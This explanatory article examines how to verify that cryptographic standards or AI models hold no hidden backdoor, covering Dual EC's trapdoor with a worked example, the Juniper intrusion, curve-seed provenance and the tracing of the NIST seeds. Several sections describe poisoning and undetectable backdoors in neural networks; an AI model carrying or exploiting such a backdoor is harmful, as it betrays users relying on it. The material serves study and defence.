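# Verifying That a Standard or an AI Model Contains No Hidden Backdoor

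## What a hidden backdoor is and what ruling one out would require

A backdoor is a hidden way, planted deliberately, for those who know of it to make a system fail or misbehave. Cryptographers have long worried about backdoors, because phones, banks and governments protect their data with published standards that intelligence agencies have sometimes helped to write. AI models now raise the same worry. A company may build its products on a model from a foreign firm, or from a laboratory that publishes little about how it trained the model. Either way, users depend on a maker they may not trust, and they want better evidence than the maker's word or nationality that nothing is hidden.

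Most known backdoors are crude. Some D-Link home routers let any browser that identified itself with a particular string of characters open their settings page without a password. Part of that string, read backwards, is "editby04882joelbackdoor". Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, describe this case and ten other real ones using the same four components: an input source (here the network connection), a trigger (the match with the string), a payload (the jump past the password check) and a privileged state (the intruder now has the owner's access). The trigger, which activates the backdoor, can be an input, as it is here, or a circumstance, such as a date on the system clock.

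By their definition, the maker knows of the construct and the user does not. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, calls a mechanism a backdoor only if it meets three tests: intent, consent and access. Both definitions depend on the maker's intention, which is hard to establish from the product alone.

### The cryptography, briefly

Cryptographers build on problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, hard to solve. A computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but if the primes are large enough, recovering them from the product would take impractically long with any publicly known method. Nobody has proved that no fast method exists, and secret services have been ahead of the public before. The British agency GCHQ had public-key cryptography a few years before academics did (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015, *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*).

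In public-key cryptography, each user has a pair of keys, which are large numbers. The user publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key, and working out the private key from the public one requires solving a hard mathematical problem. The owner of a similar pair can use the private key to compute a digital signature from a document, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In practice, the owner signs a hash of the document, which is a short fingerprint of fixed length that anyone can compute from a file. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint.

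Cryptographic keys are secure only if they are generated from numbers an attacker can't predict, so every system that uses keys needs a random number generator. In software, this is usually a deterministic program that stores a number, called its state, which is first set from an unpredictable seed. Each time the program is called, it computes an output from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later outputs, including other people's keys.

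A saboteur can use a hard mathematical problem to build a trapdoor, a backdoor that only someone with a secret value can use, even if others know it may exist. The best-documented case is Dual EC, a standard random number generator whose constants (the fixed numbers that a standard tells every user to adopt) could conceal such a value. The international version of Lotus Notes 4.0, an office program of the 1990s, used the same principle openly. It protected messages with 64-bit keys, but it also encrypted 24 bits of each key under a public key belonging to the US National Security Agency and attached the result to the message. The agency could recover those 24 bits and then had 2^40 possible keys left to try, while everyone else had 2^64, about 17 million times as many. The documentation described the feature, though Schneier and colleagues suspect that many customers never noticed.

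### Weights, training and poisoning

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on learned numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A language model is first trained mostly on text from the web, and the developer then trains it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Because no person wrote the resulting rules, someone reading the weights finds nothing like D-Link's odd string.

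Poisoning means planting a backdoor by inserting chosen examples into the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give a very simple example. They added a small red square to a random 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and changed the labels of those images to a single class. A network trained on the altered set learns to associate the square with that class, so an attacker can later get that answer by adding the square to any picture. A competent attacker also keeps accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so an ordinary accuracy test will miss the backdoor. In its glossary of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds that the trigger, which is the red square in this example, must be rare in normal use, or users will grow suspicious.

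### Planted or accidental

In 2006 a developer working on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, disabled two lines of the OpenSSL cryptographic library because they triggered warnings in a debugging tool. Those lines supplied most of the unpredictability in the random number generator. Until May 2008, affected machines produced one of only 32,767 possible key pairs, few enough for an attacker to compute them all in advance. Apple once shipped software with a single duplicated line, "goto fail", that skipped the check of a server's signature. Schneier and colleagues see no reason to think either flaw was malicious, but they point out that a saboteur with the right access could have inserted the same kind of flaw on purpose and credibly passed it off as a mistake.

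Thomas and Francillon try to distinguish intentional backdoors from accidental vulnerabilities by examining the path from trigger to payload. If the path is explicit in the program, as in the D-Link router, they call the backdoor intentional. All eleven of their real cases are of this kind. If the path runs through something that looks like a bug, it could be a deniable backdoor or an accidental vulnerability, and they concede that the two are technically indistinguishable. An investigator can look outside the product, where version records may show who made a change and when, and can ask whether the change had any legitimate purpose. But this means investigating the maker, and the answer rests on human judgement. Even a trapdoor leaves some doubt about intent. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe Dual EC as mathematically guaranteed to have a skeleton key, but observe that an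 honest designer would not have kept it. Examining the standard cannot show whether anyone did.

In AI models, a planted backdoor is even harder to distinguish from an accidental flaw. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 models that, as far as anyone knew, no one had tampered with, and searched them for the kinds of triggers that attackers plant. They found 315. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent nearly 94% of a 50,000-image test set to a single wrong class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the rating of 90% of the test reviews. A working trigger is therefore not proof that someone planted it. That also holds for today's large language models, although the count does not carry over to them because the study covered only image classifiers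 and small text models.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if nothing is known about what the data should look like, a planted trigger is just another feature of the data, and every detection method has to assume something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels unchanged. The resulting classifier was biased towards "cat" whenever somebody in a picture wore a hat. Without any tampering, a tennis ball in a picture had much the same effect for the class "tennis ball".

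Tao and colleagues say natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. For a user deciding whether to install a model, intent therefore seems mostly irrelevant. It matters more for trapdoors, which outsiders cannot exploit or find by accident, and for a government deciding whether to buy anything else from the same supplier.

### Where a backdoor can enter

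A backdoor in a standard can be hidden in four places. The first is the design of the algorithm, which a saboteur can make vulnerable to an attack the public has not discovered. The second is the constants, which may look arbitrary but have a hidden relation to each other. The third is the implementation, meaning the program or chip that carries out the standard, which can be faulty even when the standard is sound, as the Debian and Apple cases show. The fourth is delivery, since the copy that reaches users may differ from the one experts read. In 2003 an unknown intruder got into a repository of Linux source code and altered one function so that any program could take full control of the machine. Developers caught the change before it reached users.

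Each of these places has advantages and drawbacks for a saboteur. A weakness in a standard reaches everyone who adopts it and is slow to remove, but Schneier and colleagues think it usually takes many people to arrange. One engineer can plant a bug in an implementation, and it is easy to deny, but a patch removes it and any criminal can use it too once it is public.

A model also has four points of entry, though different ones:

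- **Data.** Developers collect training text and images from all over the web. NIST describes how an attacker can buy web domains that a published dataset links to and replace what is there.
- **Training.** Whoever controls the training code can alter the procedure, the libraries it calls or the source of its random numbers.
- **Weights.** Someone can modify a finished model and offer it for download. Researchers have built backdoors that survive both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training.
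- **Serving software.** This is the program that loads the weights, attaches the operator's standing instructions to each request and returns the output. Tampering here can make a perfectly clean set of weights misbehave, and no inspection of the weights will reveal it.

### One example against every input

How much an examiner can learn depends on access. With black-box access, the examiner can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the examiner can read the code or, for a model, its architecture and all its weights. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives white-box access but usually comes without its training data. NIST applies the same two terms to attackers, but its white-box attacker also knows the training data, so a defence that withstands white-box attack in that sense has passed a harder test. Even white-box access can leave a secret hidden.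 The full description of Dual EC was public, but it would not have included a secret relation between its constants.

Whatever access an examiner has to a system, one input that triggers an exploitable hole is enough to show that the hole exists, but showing that the system has none requires a claim about every possible input, including those no user would think of. Testing supports only a weaker claim.

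Suppose an examiner runs n independent tests and all of them pass. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. So 1,500 passing tests support the claim that fewer than 1 input in 500 fails, and a billion support the claim that fewer than 3 in a billion fail.

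This bound is often excellent for accidental faults, but it holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. A saboteur can pick one specific 128-bit number as the trigger. There are 2^128 such numbers, about 3.4 × 10^38, so a billion random tests have a chance of about 3 in 10^30 of hitting it. Even a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have only about one chance in 800 billion. For example, a chip that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a saboteur could build it to get exactly one pair wrong.

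The two calculations are consistent. The examiner is correct to report that fewer than 3 in a billion random inputs fail, though the true rate is some 30 orders of magnitude lower. But the backdoor still works every time for the saboteur, because he enters the trigger instead of drawing inputs at random.

Some triggers are easier to find. A red square works when added to any picture, and an examiner who guesses the right kind of trigger can search for it far more efficiently than by random trial, especially with access to the model's weights. The search then rules out only triggers of that kind.

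Ruling out a backdoor requires an argument that covers all inputs together. That argument needs a specification, which is a written or mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do. A cipher has one, but nobody has written one for a language model, because no document sets out the right answer to every prompt. The argument must also apply to the copy that is running, so it has to cover how the system was delivered and the software that serves it. Showing that a system follows its published rules may not be enough to rule out a trapdoor, because the rules themselves can contain one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) extends that difficulty to AI by showing that, under a cryptographic assumption, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In one version, the trainer follows every step of the prescribed training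 procedure and rigs only the random numbers it uses.

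## How the Dual EC random number standard could hide a trapdoor

In June 2006 NIST made Dual EC one of four random number generators in its standard SP 800-90. Dual EC's constants are two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The standard did not explain where those points came from.

### The algorithm

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime p, meaning that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p. A fixed rule adds two points to give a third point on the curve. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) have different x-coordinates, their sum (x₃, y₃) is given by x₃ = m² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = m(x₁ − x₃) − y₁, where m = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Adding a point to itself uses the same formulas with x₂ = x₁ and m = (3x₁² + a)/(2y₁). Division here means multiplying by the inverse modulo p.

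Adding s copies of Q gives the point sQ. A computer can do this quickly even when s has dozens of digits. Finding s from Q and sQ is the discrete logarithm problem, and no publicly known method solves it on curves of the size used in practice.

The generator's state is a secret number s. Writing x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R, each round has two steps:

1. Output x(sQ), without its top 16 bits.
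2. Replace s with x(sP).

Someone who sees an output can't recover s without solving the discrete logarithm problem. But the trapdoor doesn't need s. Suppose an attacker knows a number d with P = dQ, and has recovered the point R = sQ from the output. Then

dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and x(sP) is the next state, from which the attacker can run the generator forward.

A designer can easily make such a pair of points by picking Q and d and publishing P = dQ. If P is already fixed, the designer can use the method in Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, a page by cryptographers who studied the standard. The designer picks a number e, publishes Q = eP, and computes d as the inverse of e modulo the number of points on the curve.

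### A small example

Take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with Q = (5, 1) and d = 3. Doubling Q gives m = 77/2. Modulo 17, 77 is 9 and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, so m = 81 = 13 and 2Q = (6, 3). Adding Q once more gives P = 3Q = (10, 6). The multiples of Q repeat every 19 steps, so 48Q is the same point as 10Q. Starting from state 2 and leaving out the truncation, the generator runs as follows:

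| State s | Output x(sQ) | Next state x(sP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | x(2Q) = 6 | x(2P) = x(6Q) = 16 |
| 16 | x(16Q) = 10 | x(16P) = x(48Q) = x(10Q) = 7 |
| 7 | x(7Q) = 0 | x(7P) = x(21Q) = x(2Q) = 6 |

The outputs are 6, 10, 0. Suppose the holder of d sees only the 6. Putting x = 6 into the equation gives y² = 230 = 9 modulo 17, so y is 3 or 14. Choosing R = (6, 3), the holder computes 3R = (16, 13), whose x-coordinate, 16, is the generator's state. The next output must be x(16Q) = 10, the state after that is x(16P) = 7, and the output after that is x(7Q) = 0. The holder can therefore predict both remaining outputs without learning that the generator started from 2. Choosing y = 14 would have given 3R = (16, 4), which has the same x-coordinate and so leads to the same predictions.

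On this curve anyone could find d by trying the multiples of Q until one equals P. The smallest curve in the standard, P-256, has about 2^256 points.

### The missing 16 bits

An x-coordinate on P-256 has 256 bits, and Dual EC outputs the lower 240 of them, or 30 bytes. The holder of d therefore tries up to 2^16 = 65,536 values for the missing bits. The holder can discard about half of these, because a point with a given x-coordinate exists only if x³ + ax + b is a square. For each remaining candidate R, the holder computes x(dR), treats it as the next state, generates an output from it and compares this with the generator's actual next output. A few bytes of that output are enough to identify the right candidate. On average, the holder tests about 2^14 candidates with two point multiplications each, which is trivial for a computer.

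If the generator had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, the same search would have been infeasible. Outside cryptographers gave NIST a reason to drop more bits before anyone had publicized the trapdoor. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the outputs were measurably biased, and in May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack. The obvious fix was to output far fewer bits per round, which Bernstein and colleagues point out would also have closed the back door. NIST published the standard in June without fixing the bias.

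Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Its selling point, in a 2004 NIST workshop presentation, was "increased assurance", since its security was supposed to rest on a well-studied mathematical problem. But Green (2013), in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, complains that NIST never supplied a proof connecting the generator's security to that problem, although such a proof was the only reason to accept such a slow generator.

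### Reading encrypted connections

An attacker needs some of the generator's raw output, which is available in TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. At the start of a connection, the server sends a random number unencrypted, and it uses the same generator to produce secret values for the encryption.

In 2014 a team that included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen tested the attack on real TLS software. They didn't know the d for the standard's points, so they substituted their own points. With a cluster of 16 processors, they recovered the state from the C version of BSAFE, a software library sold by RSA Security, in at most about 2.4 seconds. The Java version took up to 64 minutes, and Microsoft's SChannel took between one and three hours. OpenSSL's Dual EC did not work until they fixed a bug, though the library had passed government validation.

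The team posted its paper in April 2014. The next month, Richard George, a technical director at the NSA until 2011, told a conference that he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and show the attack working in real life, and that nobody had done so.

Much of the difference in time came from how many consecutive bytes each program revealed. TLS software often exposes only 28 bytes, which leaves 32 bits to guess instead of 16 and raises the average number of guesses from about 2^15 to 2^31. In April 2008, Eric Rescorla and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed Extended Random, an addition to TLS that made both sides send longer public random values. The US Department of Defense funded the work and, according to the proposal, wanted the longer values for "cryptographic parity", a term the proposal does not define. Bernstein and colleagues can find no security benefit in Extended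 Random, but it would have reduced the average back to about 2^15 guesses and made the attack feasible on the two larger curves, where ordinary TLS reveals too little. The proposal never became a standard. BSAFE offered it as an option, but a 2012 survey of traffic found that only about one connection in 77,000 requested it.

### Who knew, and when

The first recorded question about the points came in October 2004, when John Kelsey of NIST, who co-wrote SP 800-90, asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at the workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Whoever had that private key could compute d from it. Johnson added that Q could have been generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The other method would have made it much harder for the designers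 to know such a key. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he hadn't seen why this mattered.

Three months after that exchange, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a provisional patent application that described the trapdoor in full. The application covered how to use the trapdoor to give access to "trusted law enforcement agents", and how to avoid it by deriving the points from hashes. Project Bullrun's *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* reports that the US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense in spring 2005 to ask whether it should be kept secret, and that an NSA reviewer recommended against secrecy in February 2006. So the NSA had a written description of the trapdoor before NIST published the standard. The application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard, but hardly anyone noticed it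 until December 2013. Brown has said that he was trying to make the possibility known, "at first quietly", and expected the default points to be withdrawn.

In 2005, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the attack to the X9 committee, a banking standards group drafting a parallel standard with much the same text. By Kelsey's account, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices with those points to qualify for validation, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. In his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalls that the attack "didn't seem like a real threat". He says the obvious choice would have been to replace the points with verifiably random ones, but at least one vendor had already built a product with the originals.

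The committee and NIST chose to let implementers generate their own points. SP 800-90 explained how to do this but advised against it. It also had a rule that the listed points "shall be used in applications requiring certification under FIPS 140-2", the US government's standard for cryptographic products. The rule dated from a 2004 draft, and nobody changed it when the option was added. So a maker who distrusted the NSA's points could replace them only by giving up validation for its Dual EC implementation. NIST's later history of the standard describes the option to generate other points as an initial mitigation of the problem but doesn't mention this rule.

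In March 2007 NIST changed the algorithm to update the state once more, from s to x(sP), at the end of each request. This matters when a program mixes additional input, such as the time, into the state at each request, as the standard allows. In the 2006 version, additional input usually broke the trapdoor when a request returned no more than 30 bytes. The generator combined s with a hash of the input by XOR, an operation on individual bits, and multiplied P by the result. The holder of d could work out sP but not s, and so could not compute the XOR even if the input was known. (With ordinary addition, the holder could have added the right multiple of P to sP.) In the 2007 version, the holder can compute the new state from sP and then combine it with any input that can be guessed.

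NIST said it made the change so that someone who steals the current state could not work out the previous output. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* points out that reversing the order of the output and the update would have achieved this with less computation. It suggests that the NSA noticed that the trapdoor was broken and persuaded NIST to repair it, but calls this a theory and says the purpose of the change is unclear.

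Most cryptographers heard of the problem in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Ferguson gave a short talk at the Crypto conference. They described the "possibility of a back door" and showed how whoever had generated the points could predict the output. Bruce Schneier then advised readers of Wired not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the generator.

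On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on classified documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The Times wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. The article did not name Dual EC, but it said that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered the weakness in 2007. It also said the agency had pushed the standard on the international standards body, ISO, and privately called this "a challenge in finesse". Bernstein and colleagues think the phrase refers to what the United States did in 2003, when 19 of the 24 countries voting had approved ISO's own draft on random numbers. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same points. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

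In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE. Dual EC was less common elsewhere. According to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013), 66 of 401 validated implementations of the standard included it, and only six offered no other generator.

### What mathematics could not settle

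A trapdoor was provably possible. The number of points on each of the standard's curves is prime, so some d with P = dQ must exist, and the algebra above shows what anyone who knows d can do.

The published points P and Q cannot show whether anyone knows d. Suppose one designer picks Q at random, and another secretly picks e at random and publishes Q = eP. Both procedures make every possible Q equally likely, so nobody can tell from Q which one was used. Even an outsider with unlimited computing power who computed d would confirm only that d exists, not that anyone else knew it. Someone who knows d could prove it by predicting the generator's outputs, but nobody has done so publicly for the standard's points. A party that denies knowing d cannot prove its denial afterward unless it generated the points in a way others can check.

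So the claim that the NSA planted the trapdoor deliberately rests on documents and the agency's conduct. George has offered an innocent explanation, that the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to adopt something so slow and ugly, and was happy for others to use different parameters. This fits the classified generation of the points and the request to validate existing devices, but it doesn't explain the reported payment to RSA or why Johnson could not discuss a safer way of generating Q. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either. Together with the reported memos, this evidence makes a strong case for intent, though it depends partly on newspaper descriptions of secret documents.

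### The Juniper case

In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that a code review had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen routers. Organizations use these routers to run encrypted links between sites. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018; earlier version 2016) reconstructs what happened from dozens of ScreenOS releases.

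Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008 with its own Q, and has never said how it generated that point. Dual EC was only supposed to supply starting values for a second generator, which would have hidden Dual EC's raw output. The second generator ran in a loop that continued while a counter was at most 31. But the routine that fetched the starting values set the same counter to 32, so the loop never ran and the rest of the system received raw Dual EC output.

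The same release lengthened the public random number in each connection from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack needs about 26. After another change, the router usually generated this public number before the secret key, so a single recorded connection was often enough to decrypt it. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes, but the researchers could not find out why.

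In 2012, someone got into Juniper's source code, replaced Q, and changed the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Juniper shipped official releases with the intruder's Q for about three years. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed what this allowed by buying a Juniper device, installing a Q for which they knew d, and decrypting its connections from recorded traffic.

No test of the random numbers could have caught the swap, because the output looks equally random whichever Q is in place. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS had failed to notice that the second generator never ran. In October 2013, after NIST had warned against Dual EC, Juniper told customers that its own points and the second generator protected them, although neither was in use by then. Juniper's first repair in 2015 restored its old Q, and the company committed to removing Dual EC only after the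 press had covered the researchers' results.

Checkoway and colleagues take this as a warning about any system that gives the police or an intelligence agency special access. Most discussion of such systems has focused on whether the authorities can keep their key safe. Here an intruder could get in without stealing a key, by changing one constant, which also locked out anyone who might have held the old key.

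### How NIST explained its failure

NIST told users to stop using Dual EC in September 2013. It removed the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and planned no transition period. It said that new points might have solved the problem, but that the public no longer had confidence in the generator. The final revision followed in June 2015.

Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, gives a frank account of how Dual EC was standardized. People had pointed out both the bias and the possible trapdoor while the standard was still being written. NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. In an early draft, beside a passage on the security of Dual EC, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. The editors ignored or played down outside criticism. Dual EC had a champion on the X9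 committee, which also wanted existing products to comply. Poor records made it hard to reconstruct events afterwards.

NIST also asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to review how it writes cryptographic standards. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) concluded that NIST had reconstructed events in good faith and as thoroughly as the records and time allowed. NIST had carried out a technical review but not a formal investigation. The committee recommended more in-house cryptographers, open competitions where appropriate, and enough independence to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reported that Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer the committee consulted, thought the practical damage might be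 small because few people had used Dual EC, but called the damage to NIST's credibility "considerable".

Outsiders can easily check some of the changes that followed. SP 800-90 had mentioned its NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements, and Kelsey said future documents would list all co-authors as authors. NIST also promised to identify any NSA contribution, to require public review of algorithms the NSA designs, and to publish and answer every public comment. Kelsey doubted that such rules would stop another Dual EC. He said they "might help", but thought it mattered more that NIST have its own expertise and recognize that well-funded attackers target standards.

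NIST published its new procedures in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977, *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, and said it would review and update them every five years. The 2016 edition is still the only one on the project's publications page, which NIST last updated in August 2025. A separate programme to review older cryptographic publications began in 2021.

The 2015 revision of the random number standard is still in force, with three generators built on hash functions and block ciphers (algorithms that encrypt data in fixed-size blocks). The NSA supplied the original design of one of them, Hash DRBG, which NIST then modified extensively. NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) announced a second revision, which will add another generator based on a hash function and respond to technical comments. NIST was still working on it in April 2026, according to ICMC's *NIST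 Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026), a conference listing for a talk on the planned changes.

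## Showing where a standard's constants came from

A designer can avoid the suspicion that surrounded P and Q in Dual EC by showing where the constants came from. The explanation only helps if it shows that the designer had little freedom to pick constants with a hidden property.

### Digits of pi and hashed seeds

Cryptographers call a constant a nothing-up-my-sleeve number if it comes from a source the designer could hardly have adjusted. The cipher Blowfish takes its starting tables from the binary digits of π − 3, and the hash function MD5 uses values of the sine function. The designer still chooses where in the source to start, so digits from millions of places into π would offer little reassurance, because the designer could have searched for digits that allowed a backdoor.

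Another method is to put a number, called a seed, through a hash function, use the output as the constant, and publish the seed so that anyone can repeat the calculation. A designer can't start from a constant with a special property and work out a seed for it, because nobody can run a good hash function backwards. But the designer can try different seeds until one produces a constant with that property.

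Whether that works depends on how rare the property is. If a random constant has it with probability ε, the chance that at least one of N independent constants has it is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) applies this formula to elliptic curves. Suppose one curve in 2^20 has a secret weakness. A designer who tries one curve has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a weak one. With 2^20 tries, the chance of getting at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, and with 2^23 tries it is 99.97%.

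Hashing a seed to generate constants is excellent protection against weaknesses too rare to find by trying many seeds. If Dual EC's designers had hashed a seed to get Q, trying more seeds would not have helped them learn d. Hashing does much less against a weakness that affects one curve in a million, because a designer can try seeds until one produces a weak curve.

### The BADA55 curves

The designer also chooses the recipe. A designer who wants to start from a familiar mathematical number has at least seventeen candidates, including π, e, √2, log 2 and cos 1, and at least seven reputable hash functions to apply to it, which gives at least 119 recipes. Thirteen smaller decisions with two reasonable options each, such as whether a counter starts from 0 or 1, multiply this by 2^13, to about 975,000, which is close to the 2^20 in the example above. The designer can run all the recipes, keep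 one that produces a weak curve, and write a sensible justification for every step in it.

Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, demonstrated this with a harmless stand-in for the weakness. They used recipes resembling those of real standards to find curves with a coefficient that contains the hexadecimal digits BADA55. These digits appear by chance in about one in 330,000 coefficients of 224 bits. Brainpool, a German-led group, had derived its curves from the digits of π and e, and Bernstein and colleagues count its procedure among the most restrictive in any standard. Even so, they estimate that a designer working to Brainpool's criteria could aim for a weakness that only one curve in a million has. The public sees only the published recipe and can't count the ones the designer discarded.

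### The seeds of the NIST curves

In 2000 NIST published five elliptic curves, P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, each with the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b. The number b comes from a hash of a 160-bit seed. Anyone can check the hash, but the NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, so it could have tried as many seeds as its computers allowed in search of a weak curve. P-256 and P-384 now secure much of the web.

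Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible for the seeds, remembered hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", according to a recollection printed in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Bob Reiter had written the code, and neither man could recall the details. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to whoever found the phrases behind the five seeds, or triple that if the money went to charity.

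On 15 October 2026, ten researchers at the AI company Anthropic claimed the full bounty. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the time on the computer's clock, and not from phrases. The program that generated the curves tried 20 bytes of drand48's output at a time as a seed until the resulting curve passed its tests. The researchers gave the prize, now $36,864, to the Internet Security Research Group, which runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, confirmed the donation on the group's behalf.

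According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an internal Claude model traced the seeds in under half an hour. It tested the hypothesis that the NSA had used a typical 1990s generator by writing a program to compare 34 possible combinations with the published seeds. In several seeds, the top bits of every 32-bit block were zero, which is characteristic of lrand48, a function that uses the same generator as drand48.

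The generator's state is a 48-bit number X, and each step replaces X with 25214903917·X + 11 modulo 2^48. One byte of a seed reveals only a few bits of X. Because every step is linear, a method called lattice reduction can recover the whole state from several bytes. Claude then ran the generator backwards to its starting state, which the clock had set. All ten start times it recovered fall between May 1997 and April 1998. The run that produced P-256 began on 16 August 1997, and the seed was candidate number 1,842.

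Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the result. The generator has only 2^48 states, so a random 160-bit number would have at most one chance in 2^112 of matching its output, which effectively rules out coincidence.

However, knowing the generator doesn't reveal how many start times the NSA tried. A year has about 2^25 seconds. An engineer who tested one curve for each second would almost certainly have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in 2^20, and would have had about a 3% chance of finding one with a weakness that affects one in 2^30. So the discovery makes a very large search implausible but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The main evidence against a smaller search is that the NSA never mentioned the clock. A saboteur who had searched through innocent-looking start times would presumably have published the recipe as a cover story.

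About twice as many seeds pass the known tests as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the difference. This conflicts with news.at's *P-256 und die NSA*, which reports that the NSA published the first valid candidate each time. Infobae adds that the researchers could not explain the seed of another NIST curve, B-163, or the base points (the fixed points from which users compute their public keys) of four of the five P-curves. The base points are less worrying because anyone who could solve discrete logarithms from one point on these curves could solve them from any other.

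Long before the seeds were traced, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that a hidden weakness was unlikely however the NSA chose the seeds. There are about 2^256 possible values of b for P-256. If the NSA tried a trillion seeds, or about 2^40, it could expect to find a weak curve only if at least one curve in 2^40 was weak, or about 2^216 in total. Valsorda finds it implausible that nobody in universities or industry would have found such a large class in 25 years. He also points out that the NSA, unlike the holder of d in Dual EC, would have had no secret key, so anyone else who discovered the weak class could have attacked the same curves, which the US government itself uses.

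Bernstein and Lange are less willing to rely on the public research, because whoever generates a curve may know of differences in security that outsiders don't. GCHQ's early lead in public-key cryptography shows that this can happen. But the NSA would have had to keep such a lead for more than 25 years, on one of the most heavily studied problems in the field. This and what is now known about the seeds make a deliberate weakness in the NIST curves improbable, though nobody has proved there isn't one.

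### Rigidity

A designer can state the goals and take the first curve that meets them, instead of explaining a seed. Cryptographers call a design rigid if the stated criteria leave almost no choice. The usual example is Curve25519, which Bernstein introduced in 2006 and many web connections now use. Its equation is y² = x³ + 486662x² + x modulo the prime 2^255 − 19, which is very close to a power of two and so makes arithmetic fast. Bernstein wanted the smallest coefficient of x² that met conditions on speed and on the number of points on the curve and on a related curve.

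This still left him to choose among three coefficients that met his main conditions: 358990, 464586 and 486662. He rejected the first two because each gave a prime slightly below 2^252, so a user's secret key could in theory equal that prime. The chance of this is negligible, but he thought it easier to change the coefficient than to discuss the problem. His reason is sensible, but another designer could just as sensibly have kept 358990.

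Valsorda thinks rigidity is overrated because "there is no such thing as an objectively best choice" and reasonable people can defend different ones. Still, a designer with a few defensible choices is much less likely to find a weak one than a designer with a million. If critics can think of 100 defensible variants of a design, and one curve in 2^20 is weak, the designer's chance of finding a weak curve among them is about one in 10,000.

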